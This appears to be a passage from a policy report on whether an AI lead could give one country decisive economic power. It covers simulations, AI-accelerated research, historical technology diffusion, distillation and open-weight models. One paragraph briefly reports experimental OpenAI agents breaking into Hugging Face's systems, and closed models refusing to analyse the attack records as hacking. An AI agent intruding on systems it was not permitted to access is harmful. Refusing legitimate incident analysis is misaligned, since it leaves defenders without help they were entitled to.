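Sytsma counts the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap was still widening. But on average, the leader's income in these runs was only about 30% higher after 20 years. Gaps of that size are common between rich countries today and give neither side any obvious power over the other.

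A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, because in the model's equations, whether a gap closes does not depend on the size of the lead. Even a two-year head start fades if the parameters favour convergence, while three months can be enough to create a lasting gap under other parameters.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, which represents an intelligence explosion in the model. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 came from the loop between income and hardware, and only two came from the flywheel alone. A flywheel tends to run into a hardware shortage as deployment grows, and the hardware loop then takes over.

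### How much late countermeasures helped

Sytsma then modelled two policies that a follower could still adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" tries to slow both the leader's research and its hardware production, for instance by cutting off advanced chips and other supplies. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third countries through technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy averted within the 20 years.

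| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to avert the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. If it began early enough, strong denial averted the gap in about a quarter of the cases with an explosion.

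Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this for intelligence explosions, but much less for the other cases, where strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial and worked almost as well when it came somewhat later. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, because the leader's advantage was not yet decisive if a follower five times poorer can still avert the outcome.

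Denial's poor results against an explosion follow partly from the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5, so the policy can remove only a very weak explosion. The model also assumes that the follower has something to withhold. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines and China could withhold minerals, but most countries have nothing that the leader couldn't buy elsewhere, and a follower might lose control of such supplies before the leader became five times richer.

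### Why the shares are not probabilities

The table's figures of 39% to 62% depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not the chance that one country will end up a hundred times richer than its rival. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. Any positive λx makes the gaps widen, so the choice of range alone meant that about 62% of the runs would diverge. The range reflects how little anyone knows, and Sytsma does not present the results as a forecast.

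Whether a run reached the hundredfold gap depended mostly on whether λx was positive, meaning that a lead in AI makes itself bigger. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached the gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or between 5% and 6%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a positive λx, and accepted all the other ranges, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

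The upper limit for λx rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves as if its compute doubled every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, adding three times the normal rate, that half of that progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The quarter is the crucial number because it represents how well the leader can stop others from copying, which nobody has measured.

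Another problem is that the calculation gives the amount by which the leader would pull away each year, while λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader's advantage is smaller than that, a λx of 0.5 gives a slower divergence than the calculation implies, and if it is larger, a faster one.

The simulations' lower limit for λx, −0.30, may be too cautious, because it leaves out the possibility that AI is much easier to copy than past technologies. If Chinese companies had only copied, their average lag of seven months would mean a λx of about −1.7. The true figure is probably closer to zero, because these companies also make advances of their own and because copying a model is easier than copying everything an economy does with it.

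The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. With plentiful hardware, the gaps close only if β·ρ is smaller than λx·λz, which is at most 0.108 when λx is negative. But β and ρ each range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. Most of the runs that converged probably did so because hardware was scarce.

The effects of other simplifications are harder to measure. In the main version of the model, AI can replace people perfectly in every task. Sytsma also worked out a version in which AI is an imperfect replacement, and found that a decisive advantage remained possible but would arrive at a different time. Even that version assumes that AI is a fairly good replacement, and it leaves out the weak links described in the previous section.

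The model also keeps its parameters fixed for 20 years, though followers might put more effort into copying as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that this could make an endlessly widening gap settle at a very large but finite size instead. The model includes hardly any trade, although the follower could grow richer by buying the leader's products. It also leaves out market power and alliances through which several followers could pool their efforts.

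The model has only two economies and a single product, and these are its worst simplifications for the question of control. The follower has no third supplier to turn to, and the model can't represent a leader that is far ahead in designing medicines but level with the follower in growing wheat.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI already does a lot of the work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal figures up to August. AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by a member of the company's research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay. The company believes it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

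These figures measure effort, which can grow much faster than progress. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once, and people did nearly all of the high-level planning. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, partly because compute is limited. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more modest estimate, in which AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and later 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. If engineering took up half of the researchers' time, research as a whole would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

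The best evidence of a bigger effect comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that was given unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways.

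The faster progress may have come from a new training method, which can have that effect once without setting off a loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may have been getting the same benefit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools.

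In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

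This looks like a self-feeding loop, but it could also be a one-time gain from delayed research. gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem in early 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary human research could have arrived at once. That fits the timing well, and it would not happen again. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the sample of code was small, and that by this measure OpenAI's models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

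Those models did improve a great deal, mostly through later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader measures do not show the same jump, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that differences in how well models use longer answers might explain the mismatch.

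Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. AI might be helping a lot while research gets harder, so that progress stays steady, and a company can release models more often without each one being a bigger advance. The October statement deserves more weight because it gives figures, while the later one was a remark in an interview.

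As of late 2026, AI is probably speeding up AI research, by anywhere from a small amount to nearly double. This doesn't show that λx is positive, because λx describes the gap between two countries and all of this evidence is about individual American companies. If Chinese researchers get nearly the same help from models a few months older, both countries speed up together. The American lead in released models did not clearly grow during 2026, and Kimi K3 narrowed it on some measures. But companies may keep their best research systems to themselves, so a loop could start inside one of them before it appeared in the public rankings.

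For now the evidence looks more like Sytsma's stable gap than an intelligence explosion, although the same lag in months puts the follower at a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up.

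## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and who gained

Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, which is one reason many economists expect AI to raise it slowly too. Slow diffusion would delay the leading country's gains, but it could also delay the countries trying to catch up. A technology has to spread from one country to another and then through each country's firms and institutions, and these two steps can happen at very different speeds.

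Suppose a technology eventually raises a country's output from 100 to 150, and a second country gets it five years after the first. If the technology spreads steadily through each economy over 30 years, the first country is never more than about 8% ahead, and the gap closes once both have fully adopted it. If it spreads in only five years, the first country gets the whole gain before the second has started, and is briefly 50% ahead. But if the second country never uses the technology more than half as much, its output stops at 125 and the first country stays permanently 20% ahead.

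### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1919. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

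Steam-powered factories had a central engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, as Rinehart (2026) explained to the US Senate's banking committee. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But that meant rebuilding, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked.

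Rinehart says that factory electrification sped up only after 1914–17, and credits looser regulation. David gave more weight to cheaper electricity from regional power companies. Either way, a factory owner with the world's best generator would have gained little from it in 1890. A lead of a few months in AI models would matter just as little if firms needed decades to reorganise around them.

### Inventing a technology or using it widely

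In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that rose furthest were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. The older "leading sector" view is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) explains, the gains under the older view would come soon after the invention and depend on brilliant scientists, while gains from diffusion would take decades and depend on large numbers of ordinary engineers.

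Ding's first case is Britain, which industrialised between about 1780 and 1840. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said Britain got ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its economy. Britain could adopt the machinery widely because it had more people with basic technical skills, some of whom learned them at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. The leading-sector account attributes Britain's lead to cotton, the fastest-growing new industry, but British productivity and industrial output did not start to rise sharply until decades after the main spinning inventions.

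The timing counts against the leading-sector view, but Britain is a poor test because it did well at both inventing and using machines. Other explanations for its rise, such as cheap coal and colonies, have little to do with either. Ding said on a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book is not a complete explanation of Britain's rise. It examines how technology gave Britain its lead, if technology was the main cause.

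The United States and Germany are a better test, because Germany was ahead in science. Between 1870 and 1914 it led the world in chemicals and had some of the best research universities. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers using machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for a few products and then for sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Land-grant universities across the country trained the mechanical engineers they needed. Electricity can't have contributed much, since most American factories had not yet reorganised around it. But the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of land, coal and oil, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from engineers.

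In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It reached about 90% of the US level of total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces with its workers and capital, and then stalled. Ding argues that American firms adopted computers more widely than Japanese firms because the United States had more software engineers. American universities were quicker to set up computer science courses, and the country took in many more foreign students and workers than Japan did.

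Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector view predicted a change of leader and none happened. But in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a round table by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) on Ding's book, the political scientist David Kang argues that Japan never had enough people to catch up, and that its governments failed to carry out reforms. Ding replies that he is comparing efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's total output did reach 71% of the American level. His reply answers the point about population quite well but the point about reforms less well, and he accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall.

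Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, point out that the book doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training will work. Ding concedes this. The training that worked was evening lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another, so it is easy to find the institutions that helped a country once you know it won. Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, adds that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary in patents.

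Three cases can't prove a theory like this, but they make it doubtful that being first with an invention is enough. They don't rule out a lasting lead, since Britain led for most of the 19th century and the United States has led for more than a century since. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because more of its colleges can train ordinary AI engineers and its universities work more closely with industry. Many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing, which makes AI much easier to adopt. If he is right, the United States could pull ahead even with a model no better than China's.

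But his theory is about which great power grows fastest, and does little to explain whether that country can control the others. Wei and Solingen ask whether a country that depends on foreign platforms and standards can spread a technology freely. A country could train thousands of engineers to use another country's AI and still be very vulnerable to the supplier cutting it off.

### Britain tried to keep its machines to itself

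Britain spent more than a century trying to stop its technology from spreading abroad. A 1718 law banned recruiting skilled workers to go abroad, and workers who refused to come home could lose their property. Between 1750 and the mid-1780s, Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, tools and plans, and of many tools for making iron and steel.

Samuel Slater got around these laws by remembering how the machines worked. He had been an apprentice in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines were among the best in the world. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for New York, reportedly posing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, owned spinning machines that nobody could get to work properly. Slater and local craftsmen rebuilt them to Arkwright's design, and by the end of 1790 they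 were spinning cotton by water power in Pawtucket.

Many people took British textile technology abroad despite Britain's efforts to keep it at home. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell of Boston toured British mills around 1811, memorised what he could of the power loom and had a version running in Massachusetts a few years later. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the remaining bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

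The laws may still have delayed Britain's competitors. Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, so the Americans were about 20 years behind when Slater's mill opened. That gap is far longer than any current lead in AI, yet the United States caught up with Britain and then overtook it.

Britain couldn't stop workers such as Samuel Slater from taking what they knew about textile machinery abroad. An AI company can keep a model's parameters on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, although it can't take back an open model that others have downloaded. But its researchers can still change jobs and take with them what they know about training the next model.

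### The machines spread but the gap grew

The best historical argument for the claim is that most of the world fell far behind even though anyone with the money could buy British machinery after 1843. According to Comin and Mestieri, average income in the countries that Maddison classed as Western, a group that includes Japan, was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000.

In the cotton industry, buying the same machines did not make workers equally productive. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around the world in 1910 for *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). Mills in India and China used much the same equipment as those in Britain and the United States, often bought from the same English firms. But one mill worker in New England did about as much work as six in India, China or Japan, largely by tending more machines. Clark found that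 differences in equipment or training explained little of this gap.

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. In a follow-up covering 25 technologies and 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri measured separately how late each technology arrived and how much people then used it.

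Comin and Mestieri compared the shapes of diffusion curves to separate how late a country got a technology from how much it used it. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more slowly. If a country gets computers ten years late but then uses them just as much, its curve has the same shape but sits ten years to the right. If it gets them on time but uses half as many, its curve is lower throughout. Comin and Mestieri also adjusted for richer countries buying more of everything.

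| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in adoption (years) | Use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

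Adoption delays shrank greatly, and they shrank fastest outside the West. Across the 25 technologies overall, though, non-Western countries used later inventions less relative to the West than they had used earlier ones. For a technology invented a century later, relative use was about 40% lower. This trend is uneven, since the gap is bigger for cars and telephones than for the internet, a later invention. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these patterns of diffusion raise the income gap by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so diffusion accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Late arrival mattered most in the 19th century and lighter use in the 20th. The model doesn't include the reasons countries used technologies less, so the underlying causes could still be poor schooling, bad government or colonial rule.

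Countries' levels of use of a given technology tend to converge as it ages. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that they converged by an average of 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. That is slower than the 9% that RAND's model uses as its minimum rate for catching up in deployment, but convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. However, new technologies keep arriving before poorer countries have caught up on the old ones.

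Newer technologies may be spreading faster and more evenly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added recent digital and renewable energy technologies to the data. The average delay in adoption fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. Developing economies still used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, but the gap appeared to be narrowing for the newest technologies. Those technologies have had little time to spread, so it is too early to rely on this result.

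The split in incomes that followed industrialisation, which historians call the Great Divergence, is a serious precedent. Most countries fell behind for well over a century despite buying the leader's technology. But they fell behind a group of countries rather than a single one. Britain lost its own lead within about a century because the United States, Germany and later Japan learned to use the machines as well as Britain did.

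Britain did control some foreign industries during that time. In 1896 its government in India put a 3.5% tax on cloth from Indian mills to match the duty on imported cloth, so that the duty would not protect Indian mills against competition from Lancashire. Indian mill owners objected but could not stop the tax. Britain had this control because it ruled India, which it had begun to conquer before its factories existed. Industrial strength helped Britain maintain that rule, but it would not have enabled Britain to impose such a tax on mills in Massachusetts, which it did not rule.

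### The White House asks whether it will happen again

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI could cause a second divergence. It left the question open, but its figures rank the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

| Measure | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|
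| Private investment in AI, 2024 | United States, $109 billion | China, $9 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2013–24 | United States, more than $470 billion | All EU countries, about $50 billion |
| Large AI systems built by 2024 | United States, 154 | Rest of the world, 177 |
| Use of the Claude model per person | Israel and Singapore | – |
| Share of visits to ChatGPT, November 2025 | United States, 19% | Rest of the world, 81% |

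The US lead is largest in investment and much smaller in models. The council quotes a Microsoft report which found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but that the furthest behind of them, Israel, trailed the United States by just 11 months. The investment figures also exaggerate the gap with China, whose government was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025. Even the well-known figure that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute comes from data that covered only 10% to 20% of the total.

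Use of AI is spread far more widely than investment in it. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. This looks more like the old divide between rich and poor countries than like one country leaving the rest behind, with the poorest countries still behind but China, India and Brazil now on the better side.

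The council also collected estimates of how much AI will raise output. For the United States over ten years, they range from about 1% (Acemoglu) to 45% (a Bank for International Settlements paper). By comparison, a 2010 study found that information technology had raised US output by about 14%. The AI estimates all assume that AI can't fully replace people, which leaves out the case in which an AI lead would matter most. The council says that AGI is generally outside the scope of its paper.

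The council sometimes interprets the evidence too favourably to its own argument. It says that AI investment raised US output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" of AI's long-run effect. But those estimates are mostly about the gains from using AI, and the 1.3% comes from building data centres. A country can spend a lot on data centres that turn out to have little use. The council also finds it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew more than twice as fast as the G7 countries between late 2022 and late 2025. The partnership launched only in December 2025, so it can't have caused that growth.

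### Is AI spreading faster?

AI has reached most countries almost immediately. Mobile phones and the internet had already reached rich and developing countries within a few years of each other (Comin 2016), and anyone with both can now use a chatbot. Unlike railways and electricity, chatbots did not need a new network.

Use is less even. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. The average was about 25% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 14% in the "Global South", and the gap had widened since the first half of the year, much as Comin and Mestieri would predict. But these figures count everyone who used AI at all equally, whether they asked a chatbot for a recipe or used it to run a company.

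The figures for American businesses vary even more. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, that 45% of businesses paid for an AI subscription by the end of 2025, and that only about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. The last figure, from the US Census Bureau, is the most relevant to output. It had risen quickly, from less than 4% two years earlier.

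In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to build useful products from each advance, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes could do serious harm have good reason to move even more slowly.

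Their critics include the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that past technologies could not spread until people learned to use them, while a sufficiently capable AI could learn a job much as a new employee does. An AI company could also automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change anything, which is how the intelligence explosion described in the previous section would begin.

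In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), members of both camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until something like AGI arrived, and that AGI would not be normal if it came soon. That makes the history of electricity a good guide to AI that helps people with their work, but a much worse one to AI that can do the whole job. The surveys from 2024 and 2025 mostly measure use of the first kind. AI agents that work alone for hours are newer, and nobody yet has comparable figures on how widely firms in different countries use them.

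AI's effect on productivity is harder to see than its effect on investment. The Council of Economic Advisers treats productivity as a lagging indicator, because firms have to adopt a new technology and then adapt to it. It notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s.

The productivity gains from AI may already have started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a Stanford researcher's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, looking weak while firms spend time and money reorganising and then rising once the new ways of working bring results. That happened with electricity and computers, but one good year is weak evidence that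 it is happening now, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for many reasons.

The costs are easier to see. The big American AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their demand has raised the prices of memory chips and, in turn, of consumer electronics. Buyers in other countries pay those higher prices too, whether or not they use AI.

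If AI starts to do whole jobs, the leading country could gain much faster than Britain or the United States did, but followers could also speed up. An AI that could reorganise a firm would help countries with few experienced managers more than it would help the United States, provided those countries had the electricity to run it and the money for new machines.

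## Copying, open-weight models and how much being best matters

Whether a country can find a good enough substitute for the leader's AI depends on how quickly the leader's discoveries reach other companies and whether those companies let people download the resulting models.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can read published research, hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers, or learn from its products that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how much such methods help companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, a group that includes many Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

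Knowing that a method works saves a rival from wasting years on ones that don't. A small team of academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. A government can do little about this, because a company can't reliably hide that something is possible while selling it.

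Published research helps both sides. American companies invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found in March 2026 that some Chinese advances in model design and training had become industry standards. A government that restricted publication would also slow its own researchers, and researchers elsewhere would keep publishing.

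Staff know things that companies don't publish, as Samuel Slater did. The movement of researchers between countries has probably helped the United States more than China so far. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Governments can use visas and employment rules to influence where people work. But if the United States made it harder for foreign researchers to stay, some would take what they know to its rivals.

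Distillation probably helps followers most, and governments can do more to slow it. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by using its answers to train smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows how these smaller models scored on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used at a time | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
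| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen models | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest kept much less, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

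Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Companies can check their customers more carefully and governments can punish cheating, but stopping distillation completely would be very hard. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. MiniMax's total would be less than 0.25% of one day's traffic at that one company.

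Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models tend to do better on tests than on other work, and the follower still needs to train its model by trial and error. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it. Copying therefore helps rivals stay close to the leader but doesn't help them overtake it. This limit matters much less to a country that only wants an alternative than to a company that wants to be first.

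### How far behind open models are

The best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is too small to be statistically clear. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. The four-month lag is slightly longer than the three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

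More recent tests of particular skills show similar or longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking in October, and about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. AI scores on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag on it is large.

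The House committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example was Zhipu's newest open model, which an American developer judged in September to be comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from five months earlier. But five months is hardly different from six, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was slightly longer.

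Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each starting with a big advance by a closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, which began the reasoning period, and about five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent period. But closed models also came out more often, every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the current one, so open models matched o1 about two releases later and Opus 4.5 about three releases later. Open models were taking less time to match a given closed model, but they weren't clearly getting closer to the newest one.

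Kimi K3 may have changed that, since it scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same tests. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because it comes with better software and partly because developers can train a model specifically for public tests.

### What a download provides

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. The maker of a closed model can raise the price, change the terms or end access. Someone with their own copy of an open model faces none of these risks, and can also retrain it on their own data. The article's author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open models, but these points are plainly true.

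In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Leading closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safety rules classed the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, instead.

Being able to adapt a model matters a lot to countries whose languages the big companies neglect. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer used Google's open model Gemma. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run, fitted on phones and could learn from speech as well as text, which helps where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers choose models for their cost and usefulness, and that using a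 Chinese model doesn't mean they are siding with China.

A country that downloads a model still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and serving a national health system would take many more copies. US export controls limit which countries can buy such chips. Smaller models need far less hardware, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

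An open-weight release doesn't include the next version either. Retraining Qwen on Ugandan languages makes it more useful in Uganda, but it doesn't produce the next Qwen. Very few countries have the compute to build such a model, and even China is short of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

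### Many downloads and little money

Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, more than American models, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). But downloads are a poor guide to how much work the models do. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that models with fewer than one billion parameters make up 83% of the site's downloads of models whose size is known. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, such as Kimi K3, make up 1%.

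Usage figures are more informative. Chinese open models' share of use on the platform OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). On Vercel, a similar platform, Chinese open models handle about a third of tokens but account for less than 4% of customers' spending, according to Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), an essay on the future of the Chinese and US AI industries. But 龙 (2026), in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, gives almost the same share of Vercel's traffic for open models from all countries, so the Chinese share may be lower.

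If the shares in Huxiu's essay are right, Vercel's customers pay at least 12 times as much per token for the other models. Chinese companies pay to train their models, while much of the money from running them goes to American companies that supply the chips, cloud services and platforms.

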